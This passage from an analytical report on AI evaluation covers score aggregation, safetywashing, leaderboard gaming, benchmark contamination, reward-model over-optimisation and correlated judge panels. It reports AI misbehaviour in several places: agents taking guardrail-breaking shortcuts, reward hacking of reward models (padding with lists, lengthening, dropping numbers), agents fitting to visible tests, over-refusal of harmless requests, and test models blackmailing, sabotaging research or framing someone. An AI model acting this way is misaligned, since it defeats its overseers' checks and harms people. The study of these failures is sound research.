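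Artificial Analysis's version, AutomationBench-AA, divides these checks into objectives, which the agent must achieve, and guardrails, which it must not break. A task scores zero if the agent breaks any guardrail, and otherwise scores the percentage of objectives completed. An agent that completes nine of ten objectives but breaks one guardrail scores zero, while an agent that completes two and breaks no guardrails scores 20%.

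This prevents compensation within a task but not between tasks, because the final score averages all the tasks. Suppose an agent can safely complete half of each task's objectives, or complete all of them by a shortcut that has a 40% chance of breaking a guardrail. The shortcut has the higher expected score, 60% against 50%, so a developer who trains for the average would encourage it.

A gate on the whole benchmark would remove this incentive, but it would also have removed all the scores, because every model evaluated at launch in July broke some guardrails, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Gemini 3.5 Flash completed 15.0 objectives per violation and Claude Opus 4.8 completed 13.5.

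The Intelligence Index is a weighted average, so once the benchmark is included in it, high scores can again offset low ones. The index has no hallucination threshold that models must meet, so a model that hallucinates more can make up the loss with a higher coding score.

### The safetywashing study

Separate scores for capability and safety are useful only if they measure different things. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether common safety benchmarks measure something other than capability. "Safetywashing" means presenting capability gains as progress on safety.

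They standardised the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks and took the first principal component, which explained about 71% of the variation, as each model's capability score. They then scored every safety benchmark so that higher meant safer, and calculated its rank correlation with the capability score. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another.

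| What a high score means | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises everyday moral norms | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoids common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Gives answers that people tend to prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Resists people's attempts to get past its safeguards | Human Jailbreaks | −0.31 |
| Does not repeat the user's opinion back | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
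| Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −0.88 |

About half of the safety benchmarks were highly correlated with capability. Similar-sounding measures could also have very different correlations. The Brier score, a common measure of whether a model's confidence is justified, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, but the root mean squared calibration error had one of only 0.20.

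The Brier score adds calibration error to a second term, which shrinks as a model becomes more accurate. A model that is right 90% of the time and always states 90% confidence has a Brier score of 0.09. A model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence has a worse score, 0.24, even though both models are perfectly calibrated.

### Replies and later evidence

The commenter shash42 objected to *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a summary of the study on the forum LessWrong, that the correlations describe how developers built past models more than what the benchmarks measure. More capable models may be newer and have had more safety training. If developers start removing knowledge of weapons from their best models, the correlation for WMDP could become positive. Someone could also lower a benchmark's correlation by choosing which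 models to include. Co-author adamk agreed that the correlations might not last and called them a starting point for finding problems that will persist as models grow.

Another commenter, nostalgebraist, pointed out that a high correlation matters little if scores hardly differ between models, because no developer could then advertise a large gain. adamk largely agreed with this too.

Later results support the first objection. In their audit of agent-safety benchmarks, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.44 across 21 models between general knowledge and avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. Across 40 models, the correlation was only −0.16, though the uncertainty is large enough that the true correlation may not have changed. Safety also differed by developer among models with similar knowledge scores, which suggests that developers' choices matter.

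In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) extended the question to 56 benchmarks and 53 models. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with each other, and for privacy and unsafe behaviour the correlation with capability was negative. Accuracy on BBQ, a widely reported bias score, resembled reasoning tests more than it resembled other bias tests. BBQ questions ask, for example, which of two people is strong when the text doesn't say, and a model may answer wrongly because of prejudice or poor reasoning.

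Desai and colleagues also found that benchmarks graded by a language model tended to agree with one another whatever they were supposed to measure. Some of the apparent structure in safety scores may therefore come from the grading.

The safety benchmarks that remain after removing those that track capability do not all measure the same thing. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reuses the 2024 data and reports that many of the remaining benchmarks had very low correlations with one another, although three jailbreak tests agreed closely.

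Capability can help with safety in some settings. *LPS-Bench* (2026) reports that models better at following instructions were generally safer in long computer tasks, counting only attempts with a clearly safe or unsafe result. But in *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability and slightly lower, by 0.09 points, on safety.

### Capability and safety in one index

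Suppose an index gives half its weight to capability and half to a safety score that averages ETHICS, TruthfulQA, MT-Bench and a sycophancy test. A developer trains a larger model without doing any safety work. Capability rises by 10 points, scores on the first three tests rise by 8 points each, and the sycophancy score falls by 8. The safety score rises by 4 points and the index by 7, even though the new model is more sycophantic.

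Multiplying scores instead of adding them can still hide which one improved. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) measures how often models write safe, workable plans for robots. This rate almost exactly equals the share of plans that are workable multiplied by a measure of safety awareness. Between the smallest and largest Llama models compared, the share of workable plans rose from 0.5% to 52.5% and safety awareness rose from 41.4% to 52.0%. The product rose from 0.2% to 27%, but it would have reached 22% even if safety awareness had not improved.

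A test whose scores correlate with capability can still be useful. Someone choosing a model wants it to avoid false claims, whether this comes from safety work or greater knowledge. But the correlation misleads people who want to know whether safety work succeeded, or whether safety is keeping pace with capability. An evaluator can serve both groups by reporting such tests separately and stating their correlation with capability, as Ren and colleagues recommend.

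Averaging is especially unhelpful when models that do better on one safety test tend to do worse on another. Desai and colleagues found that models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. A model that refuses everything scores 100 on the first kind of test and 0 on the second, and a model that refuses nothing scores the reverse. Both models are useless but average 50, whereas the geometric mean and the minimum would give each of them zero.

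### Profiles and Pareto comparisons

An evaluator can avoid choosing a formula for combining scores by publishing a profile, which lists each score separately. Artificial Analysis does this for AutomationBench-AA, with separate charts for the gated score, the objectives completed regardless of violations, and the objectives completed per violation.

Separate scores can expose weaknesses that an average hides. *DeepSight* (2026) compares 14 models on severe risks and reports that none came first on more than two dimensions. DeepSeek-R1 did best on a test for deliberate underperformance but worst on WMDP.

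Scale AI's *Fortress* pairs each dangerous request with a similar harmless one and publishes two scores, one for harmful answers and one for needless refusals. But its leaderboard ranks models by the first score and puts the second in brackets. A model that refused everything would rank first, and readers would see the problem only if they checked the score in brackets.

A Pareto comparison requires no weights and ranks one system above another only when the first is at least as good on every metric and better on at least one. The following results from Shepard and Salimans date from April 2026.

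| Model | Tasks completed | Cost per task | Models that are both better and cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 9.9% | $1.80 | None |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.6% | $0.54 | None |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 7.6% | $1.93 | Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3% | $1.81 | Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Haiku 4.5 | 1.5% | $0.18 | None |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 1.2% | $0.19 | Haiku 4.5 |

A buyer can rule out three of the six models without deciding what a completed task is worth. But Opus 4.7 leads Gemini 3.1 Pro by only 0.3 percentage points, and scores can vary by up to about 1 point between runs, so Gemini may be better on both measures.

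Pareto comparisons become less useful as metrics accumulate. If the metrics were independent, one model in a pair would beat the other on every metric half the time with two metrics, but only once in 256 pairs with nine. Real scores are correlated, so one model wins on every metric more often than that. Even so, IT之家 reported that no model led all nine tests in version 5 of the Intelligence Index.

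Developers can also exploit Pareto comparisons. A model that is best on one metric can never lose one, however bad it is at everything else, so each developer has a reason to lobby for a test that suits its own model.

### Totals that readers build themselves

The main objection to keeping scores separate is that buyers have to choose one model, so they will combine the scores anyway. Many will probably take a plain average, with weights nobody has examined, and developers will then compete on that average. Manheim lists simplicity among the qualities of a useful metric and warns that complicated metrics may motivate people less. Manheim also observes that more elaborate methods for handling disputed values usually can't replace metrics, partly because they are hard to understand and need expert analysts.

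Evaluators could instead publish several totals for different users. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis released indices for six fields, including law and medicine, and weighted each skill by how often it comes up in that field, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium*. Readers can examine such weights, but frequency is a poor guide to safety, because a skill needed once in a thousand tasks would get almost no weight even if failing at it could kill someone.

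Gates are better suited to failures of that kind, because a system the evaluator has excluded stays excluded however a buyer adds up the scores. But choosing a threshold is also a value judgement. If the safety threshold in the earlier example were 35 instead of 60, X would pass and beat Y by 95 to 65.

For the remaining metrics, an evaluator can publish the weights at which the ranking changes. X beats Y in a weighted average whenever capability gets more than about 45% of the weight. A buyer who would give it 20% or 70% can choose without settling on an exact figure, while one who would give it about 45% knows that the choice depends on a judgement that can't be derived from the scores.

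## How far developers' adaptation has distorted AI scores

The four views rest on different guesses about how developers have behaved so far. Precise measurement is enough for a ranking if score inflation is small or affects every developer equally. The case for secret tests is much stronger if some developers inflate their scores more than others. Weights based on effort require evaluators to detect which gains are real.

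Score inflation reverses the order of two models only if the worse model's inflation exceeds the better model's by more than the true difference between them.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The most detailed evidence concerns Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a leaderboard where people vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better answer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers. The researchers found that developers could test several unreleased variants of a model and publish only the best. Between January and March 2025, Meta tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4, and Google tested ten. No academic lab tested any. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard.

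The researchers entered the same small model twice to show that luck alone can produce a gain. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* replies that the identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so the difference was ordinary noise. This is true, but a developer who publishes the best of many results is exploiting ordinary noise. The copies' margins of about 21 points imply a standard error of about 11, so the best of 27 identical models would score a little over 20 points too high on average.

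The two sides also disagree about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues ran a simulation and give the gain as about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena objects that they chose the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily, and puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Even 11 points can matter in a crowded ranking. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the top model on Arena won 58% of its contests with the model in 20th place. That corresponds to a lead of about 56 points, or an average of about 3 points per place, so a gain of 11 points would be worth three or four places.

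LMArena's better argument is that the bias shrinks after release, as new votes accumulate from people who played no part in the selection. If the earlier votes still count, the bias halves once there are as many new votes as old ones. LMArena said that if more than ten models had been in private testing at once, it would mark scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in.

It also argues that private testing helps developers find their best model, which is good for users. Suppose the variants' true quality and the noise in their scores each have a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest-scoring of 27 variants will then score about 28 points above the average variant, and about half of that lead will be real.

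### Unequal access to voters' prompts

A developer with many models on Arena also sees more of what Arena's users ask. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of the data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. LMArena objects that the study understates the share of open models, which LMArena puts at 40.9%. But the study's separate figures for open-weight and fully open-source models add up to 38.6%, so the dispute is mostly about which models to call open.

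Old prompts are useful because people reuse them. About 7% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025. To estimate how much such data help, the researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on three data mixtures and compared it with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts from the leaderboard.

| Share of Arena data in the fine-tuning mixture | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
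|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

LMArena points out that a language model judged these answers, so the result doesn't measure the effect on human votes. The flat MMLU scores also don't prove that the model failed to improve, since a model can get better at conversation without learning more facts. But the experiment suggests that more Arena data gives a developer an advantage on Arena, whether or not its models are better elsewhere.

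### Entering the same model more than once

A developer can also exploit luck by publicly entering several copies of the same model. Suppose ten developers have equally good models, so each has a 10% chance of first place. If one of them enters five copies, its chance rises to 5 in 14, or 36%. The copies also change everyone's opponents, which can help or hurt the developer. Hays and colleagues prove that, with enough models and votes, the benefit of extra entries outweighs this effect for any model that could realistically win but isn't certain to.

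In simulations using Arena's published scores from January 2026, some models rose seven places or more with a single extra copy. Gains were larger in categories with fewer votes, such as coding. The simulated voters all agreed about how good each model was, so luck alone produced these gains.

The proposed remedy is to make each developer rank its own models. If a lower-ranked model outscores a higher-ranked one from the same developer, the leaderboard reduces the lower-ranked model's score to match. Suppose a developer enters two copies of a model and ranks copy 1 first. If copy 1 scores 1,060 and copy 2 scores 1,080, copy 2 drops to 1,060, and the developer gains nothing by entering it. To keep the 1,080, the developer would have had to guess in advance that copy 2 would be the lucky one.

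This creates a smaller incentive to misreport. A developer might have a strong proprietary model and a slightly weaker open-weight one that could lead the open-weight ranking. If the developer honestly ranks the proprietary model first and that model gets an unlucky score, the open-weight model drops too. Hays and colleagues show that applying the rule separately within each ranking removes this incentive.

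### Leads too small to interpret

Fixed benchmarks have a similar weakness, because a developer can test many model variants on them in private. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) calculates how many hidden variants a developer could have tried without undermining a published lead. The number depends on how similar the variants are. Variants that make the same mistakes offer fewer chances of a lucky score, so 27 of them may require no more correction than 5 to 19 independent attempts.

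The calculation hardly matters for most leads. Yang and Chen examined 394 pairs of neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, and in 391 the higher model's lead was not statistically significant, even assuming no selection. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) reports that more than one model belonged in the leading group on 12 of 14 benchmarks. Its correction for luck changed the top score by more than one percentage point on seven of them. The order of close neighbours is unreliable whether or not developers have gamed the test, so the dispute is about larger differences.

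### Training on the test task

Larger differences can come from training for the kind of task in a test. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) define this to include any use of knowledge about a test during training, such as adding exam-style questions to the data. They consider this acceptable, or at least unavoidable, but they worry that some developers do much more of it than others, which makes models hard to compare.

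They tested 56 base models, which have had no separate instruction tuning, and divided them into those trained before and after November 2023. Around then, developers began to mention such practices in their technical reports. The researchers fitted this equation to the scores:

accuracy = *α* × max(0, log *C* − *c*) + *θN* + *r*

*C* is the computing power used in pretraining, *c* is the point at which models start to do better than chance, and *r* is the score from guessing. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so *θ* is the newer models' advantage at equal computing power. That advantage was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

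The researchers then trained every model on the same practice questions before testing it again. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems. Older models improved far more than newer ones, whose advantage became small and statistically insignificant.

This could have happened for an unrelated reason, so the researchers tried to create the gap themselves. They took each older model that was large enough to compare with the newer ones and fine-tuned a copy of it. The copies gained a similar advantage over the originals, and this advantage disappeared once both groups had received the same further training.

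They also changed the format of the questions. The usual method for ARC Challenge and HellaSwag checks which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Newer models had no significant advantage under this method, but they had a large one when the researchers listed the options as MMLU does. On MMLU, the advantage disappeared when the researchers stopped listing the options. Newer models had apparently become better at multiple-choice tests without gaining much knowledge.

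Equal practice also changed the rankings. Models moved by an average of 7.7 places on GSM8K, and one moved by 21. On MMLU, the average was 4.8 places and the maximum was 16. Some of this movement is probably noise among closely matched models. But in the later experiment by Zhang and colleagues, equal practice increased agreement for 274 of 276 pairs of benchmarks, which noise would not do.

How much of the original gap counts as inflation depends on what each benchmark is meant to measure. If MMLU is meant to measure knowledge, then points gained through skill at choosing between listed options are mostly inflation. GSM8K is meant to measure mathematical reasoning, and practising on many mathematics problems may improve a model's reasoning, so calling all 19 points inflation would be too harsh. The models are also old and had at most 70 billion parameters. Leading developers may now all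 prepare so thoroughly that the differences between them have narrowed, but outsiders can't check this because they can't fine-tune most of those developers' models.

### Public questions and fresh ones

Direct evidence of gaming is rare and tends to come from insiders. In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) cite an interview in which Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said that Llama 4's "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Branford and Kraft also note that OpenAI, which funded the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, promised only verbally not to train on the questions. These cases are reasons for suspicion, but they don't show how many points anyone gained.

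Outsiders can estimate this by writing new questions that closely match a public test. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines a model's inflation gap as

inflation gap = score on the public test − score on the matched new questions

In a 2024 experiment, researchers wrote a new benchmark to match a public question-answering benchmark and used four statistical checks to make sure the two were alike. Some of the 20 models tested scored as much as 16 percentage points higher on the public version.

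*MCP-Atlas* (2026), a test of how well models use software tools, has 500 public tasks and 500 private ones. It reports the following average gaps.

| Developer | Public score minus private score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | +8.4 points |
| Google | +5.2 points |
| Anthropic | +4.8 points |
| Open-source models | +3.8 points |

If these averages applied to individual models, an OpenAI model that led an Anthropic model by 3 points on the public tasks would trail it slightly on the private ones. But the paper treats the gaps as a reason to investigate, not as evidence of contamination. The public tasks may be easier, and they may happen to suit OpenAI's models.

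Chance could also explain much of the pattern. OpenAI's average gap exceeds Anthropic's by 3.6 points. If two models get different results on a quarter of the tasks, and each half has 500 tasks, the difference between their gaps has a standard error of about 3.2 points. Averaging over several models from one developer reduces this error less than it seems to, because related models tend to fail on the same tasks.

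*GIM* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of tasks that combine several mental skills, found no such pattern. Ability estimates from its public and private questions had a correlation of about 0.97 across 47 model configurations. The typical difference between a model's two estimates was smaller than its standard error, and no model did much better on the public questions. This is good evidence that the two sets measure the same thing, but weaker evidence about adaptation, because the benchmark was new and developers had probably had little time to train for it.

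*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) tested models on paraphrased benchmark questions. Accuracy changed, but the models largely kept their order. The paper concludes that benchmarks may overstate what models can do. *YourBench* (2025) describes a system that generated new questions for seven MMLU subjects from source documents. The new questions were harder, but eight models ranked by average score kept exactly the same order. Agreement was much weaker within subjects, with a correlation of 0.38 across all 56 combinations of model and subject.

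These rewritten tests can expose a model that has memorised answers. They are much less likely to expose training on the test task, because practice with multiple-choice questions helps equally with old and new ones.

Uneven gaps can also arise without any gaming by developers. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents long engineering tasks. The agents could use some test cases while working, and the others stayed hidden until the end. Every model scored higher on the visible cases, by 18 points on average. The gap was between 10 and 22 points for ten of the eleven models, but 35 for Gemini 4 Argon. A ranking based on the visible cases would have put that model fifth instead of eighth. The gap arose because agents fitted their solutions to the cases they could check, so it is not evidence about how Google trained the model.

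### The precedent from image recognition

An older example from image recognition is more reassuring. By 2019, researchers had been comparing models on the same public test images for years, and it seemed likely that the models were overfitted to those images. Benjamin Recht and colleagues checked by collecting new test images for two popular benchmarks, including ImageNet. Models scored lower on the new images, but their rankings largely held. Zhang and colleagues cite this as one of several studies in which the rankings of image models carried over to new data.

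This supports the view that evaluators can keep using a public test for rankings even after its scores have become too high. But in image recognition, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues explain, classic benchmarks came with a training set that everyone used. Researchers could still adapt by keeping whatever scored well on the test, but they had all prepared for the same task. Developers of language models, by contrast, choose their own training data and often keep it secret, so their preparation can differ much more.

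The results for language models fit this explanation fairly well. Rankings mostly stayed the same, as they had with images, when researchers changed the questions but kept the format. They changed a lot when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave every model the same preparation. Memorised questions have therefore probably distorted broad rankings less than unequal practice has, at least among open models from 2024 and earlier. There is too little evidence to say whether this is also true of today's leading models.

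### The test setup and ARC-AGI-3

A model's score also depends on the test setup, meaning the software, instructions and limits it works under. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, and 70.3% with the standard one. Zvi Mowshowitz reported both results, which come from ARC Prize, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard setup, according to his *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, so Astra leads Fable's score only with the adapted setup.

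That gap of about 30 points could have two causes. The standard setup may prevent the model from using abilities that it has in ordinary use, which would make 70.3% too low. The 100% score may also be too high, because the adapted setup may contain help that works only on these games. Both could be partly true, so the gap doesn't show that OpenAI gamed the test. An evaluator could learn more by trying the adapted setup on new games with unfamiliar rules. If Astra kept its advantage there, the setup would be revealing a general ability. A fair comparison with rival models would also require setups adapted to them.

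A time limit can change a ranking even if neither developer has adapted to the test. In Cole and colleagues' engineering tasks, GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 when time was short, but Fable won 54.6% to 44.2% at the full limit. The right limit depends on how long a user is willing to wait.

### A comparison that would settle the ranking dispute

To find out whether adaptation has changed rankings, an evaluator would need to separate it from differences in difficulty, format and setup. The evaluator could write a large pool of questions, randomly choose half to publish and keep the rest private. Models whose training ended before publication would show how the two halves differ in difficulty for each developer's models. For models trained later,

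effect of publication = gap in later models − gap in earlier models

To detect training for the usual format, the evaluator would also need questions that test the same ability in several unfamiliar formats. The evaluator should run every model on all the tests twice, once with the same setup for every model and once with the setup its developer prefers.

If two models get different results on a quarter of the questions, the test would need about 4,400 questions in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference between their gaps at the usual 5% significance level. Measuring how each gap changed after publication would take about twice as many questions, unless the evaluator used the same questions throughout and results on them were closely correlated over time.

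If developers ranked in the same order on every set, defenders of precise measurement would be right about rankings, even if the published scores were too high. If publication made the order differ between the public and private halves, hiding the questions would be worth losing outside checks. If both halves gave the same order but the unfamiliar formats consistently gave another, secrecy would not be enough, and the evaluator would have to keep changing the kinds of task or give every model the same practice before the test.

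## What happens when the model itself adapts to the metrics

Training adapts a model to its metrics more directly than decisions about what to submit or report do. An algorithm scores the model's answers many thousands of times and adjusts the model to produce more of whatever scores well. If the score has a flaw, training can exploit it even if nobody intends to cheat. One defence is to train on several metrics at once, since an answer that exploits a flaw in one may still score poorly on the others. This works less well the more flaws the metrics share.

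### Best-of-*n* selection

The simplest way to optimise a metric leaves the model unchanged. The developer generates *n* answers to a prompt and keeps the one that scores best. OpenAI found that keeping the best of 64 answers worked better than reinforcement learning for WebGPT, an early model that browsed the web to answer questions.

Researchers measure the strength of the selection by how far it shifts the probabilities of the model's answers. The measure is called KL divergence, and its unit is the nat. For best-of-*n*,

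distance = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

With 16 answers, this is 2.7726 − 0.9375, or about 1.84 nats.

To derive the formula, let *u* be the share of the model's ordinary answers that a given answer outscores. Before selection, every value of *u* between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After selection, the probability density of *u* is *nu*^(*n*−1), because the other *n* − 1 answers must all score lower. The distance is the average logarithm of this density over the selected answers, which is ln *n* + (*n* − 1) × (average of ln *u*). The average of ln *u* is −1/*n*, so the distance is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

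*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) gives the formula as an upper bound. Real models sometimes repeat themselves, and if a model always gave the same answer, its output would not change however large *n* was.

The distance grows slowly with *n*, so best-of-*n* applies only mild optimisation pressure. Reaching 10 nats takes about 60,000 answers per prompt. In tasks such as summarisation, OpenAI could typically reach around 10 nats with reinforcement learning before the true objective began to fall.

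### The over-optimisation experiments of 2022

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured that decline in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They studied reward models, which predict human preferences and supply the score in much of language-model training. Collecting enough human judgements to check every step would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of humans and treated its "gold" scores as the truth. They then trained smaller reward models to imitate it, optimised a language model against the smaller models, and tracked the gold score.

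Both scores rose at first. Then the gold score fell while the imitation's score kept rising. If *d* is the square root of the distance, the results for best-of-*n* followed

gold score = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

where *α* and *β* depend on the reward model. The gold score peaks at *d* = *α*/2*β*. The table uses *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.25, which are invented values.

| Answers per prompt | Distance in nats | Gold score |
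|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 0.66 |

Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, with log *d* in place of the second *d*. It also needed a far larger distance for the same gain, so distance is a poor way to compare the two methods.

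Larger reward models and more training data raised the gold score that optimisation could reach. A larger language model gained less from optimisation but exploited the reward model about as much as a smaller one did, which surprised the researchers.

Regressional effects from normally distributed noise can shrink the gain from stronger selection but can't turn it into a loss. Because the gold score fell, Gao and colleagues conclude that the noise had some other distribution or that another of Goodhart's mechanisms was involved.

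The models were small by current standards and the "true" scores also came from a model, so the exact curves may not carry over. But *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. Correcting for those methods' tendency to produce longer answers did not stop the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

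### Ensembles of reward models

Eisenstein and colleagues tested whether five reward models would be harder to exploit than one. They pretrained a model five times with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each version five times on the same data. The resulting 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary answers. But when two models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 answers, they chose different ones more than half the time. This disagreement is useful because averaging the models' scores lowers the score of an answer that only one of them overrates.

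Averaging reward models did help. Best-of-*n* selection with the largest single reward models produced a summary that beat the unoptimised model's in 85.3% of comparisons. Averaging five reward models with shared pretraining raised this to 87.3%, and averaging five with separate pretraining raised it to 90%. The judge was a still larger reward model trained on the same preference data.

Reinforcement learning then exploited the flaws that all five reward models shared. Training an assistant to be helpful raised the proportion of its answers containing lists to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the human preference data. Summaries trained for quality doubled in length. Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers, which avoids numerical errors. Each reward model had learned to score these features highly, so the models agreed and averaging their scores didn't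 correct the problem.

Later work supports the same conclusion. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), training against several evaluators gave a smoother reward than training against one but ended in the same collapse. The reward kept rising while accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems fell.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, used five judge models to pick from 32 answers to each mathematics problem. Averaging all five judges' scores picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than using a single judge, and it overstated the quality of the chosen answer clearly less. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores picked detectably better answers than a plain average. The gain was small compared with the remaining room for improvement, since the average picked a correct answer for 10% of the test problems, while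 about 37% had at least one correct answer among the 32. The model that wrote the answers was correct on only 3% of attempts, so the results might differ with a stronger model.

### The limit of averaging

A short calculation explains why extra metrics help less and less. Let *k* metrics have errors with the same variance *σ*², and let any two errors have a correlation of *c*. The variance of the average error adds up *k* variances and *k*(*k* − 1) covariances, then divides by *k*²:

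[*kσ*² + *k*(*k* − 1)*cσ*²] / *k*² = *σ*² × [*c* + (1 − *c*)/*k*]

With *c* = 0.5 and four metrics, the average has 0.5 + 0.5/4 = 0.625 of the original variance. With a hundred metrics, it would have 0.505. Adding metrics shrinks only the second term. The first term is the part of the error that the metrics share, so the total can't fall below 0.5.

Afrin and Shihab work out what this means when somebody picks the answer with the highest average score. If the errors have no constant bias and their tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's, the score of the chosen answer overstates its quality, on average, by at most

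√(2 × variance of the average error × ln *n*)

The table takes errors with a standard deviation of 10 points and a choice among 16 answers.

| Metrics averaged | Error variance, relative to one metric | Limit on the overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 23.5 points |
| Four with independent errors | 0.25 | 11.8 points |
| Four with a correlation of 0.5 | 0.625 | 18.6 points |
| Any number with a correlation of 0.5 | at least 0.5 | at least 16.7 points |

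A longer search can cancel the benefit. With four metrics correlated at 0.5, choosing among 84 answers instead of 16 brings the limit back to 23.5 points. A set of metrics resists optimisation better than a single metric, but a developer who optimises harder because of this added protection can easily lose it.

An evaluator can't find a shared error by checking whether the metrics agree. If four judges all add 10 points to any answer that contains a list, their scores look exactly as they would if lists made answers 10 points better. Afrin and Shihab prove that this holds in general. To tell the two cases apart, the evaluator needs evidence from outside the panel, such as an answer a program can check or the judgment of experts.

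### Panels of judge models

Several research groups have measured how often judge models make the same mistakes. They convert the average correlation into an equivalent number of independent judges:

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*c*)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to classify how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their votes with those of 100 people per item. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product data. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two answers.

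| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues, small open models | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

In Kohli's study, the panel beat its best single member on only one dataset, by 0.2 percentage points. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same ability would almost never agree on a wrong answer.

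The studies disagree about whether choosing judges from different developers helps. In *SynthAVE*, errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so using a new family helped more than using a new prompt. But Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies were about as correlated as three Gemini models were with one another. Mixing strong and weak judges made the correlation much lower, but on general questions the mixed panel's majority vote was slightly less accurate (91.5%) than that of the three strong judges (93.3%).

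The 0.56 correlation for those three judges may be too high. They disagreed with the reference answers on only about 8% of items, so a few wrong reference answers could account for much of the overlap. If 4% of the reference answers were wrong and each judge made mistakes on 4% of items, with no correlation between the judges' mistakes, the measured correlation would still be about 0.46. Hossain and colleagues found that wrong reference answers hardly affect the result for the small open models, but those models make many more mistakes of their own.

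This explanation works less well for their safety data, where the three judges had a correlation of 0.60 and disagreed with the reference answers 29% of the time. Either the judges share blind spots about safety, or they share a view of it that differs from the labellers'. Both are a problem for an evaluator who uses such a panel to grade a safety test.

All these correlations were also measured on ordinary answers. The relevant correlation is the one on optimised answers, which could be higher because training pushes a model towards whatever every judge overrates.

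### Training on test-like cases

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic, May 2026) compares several ways of training away one kind of misbehaviour. The tests put Claude Sonnet 4 in invented situations where it could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The table gives the average rate of misbehaviour across the three situations. Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write.

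| Extra training | Amount | Misbehaviour on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
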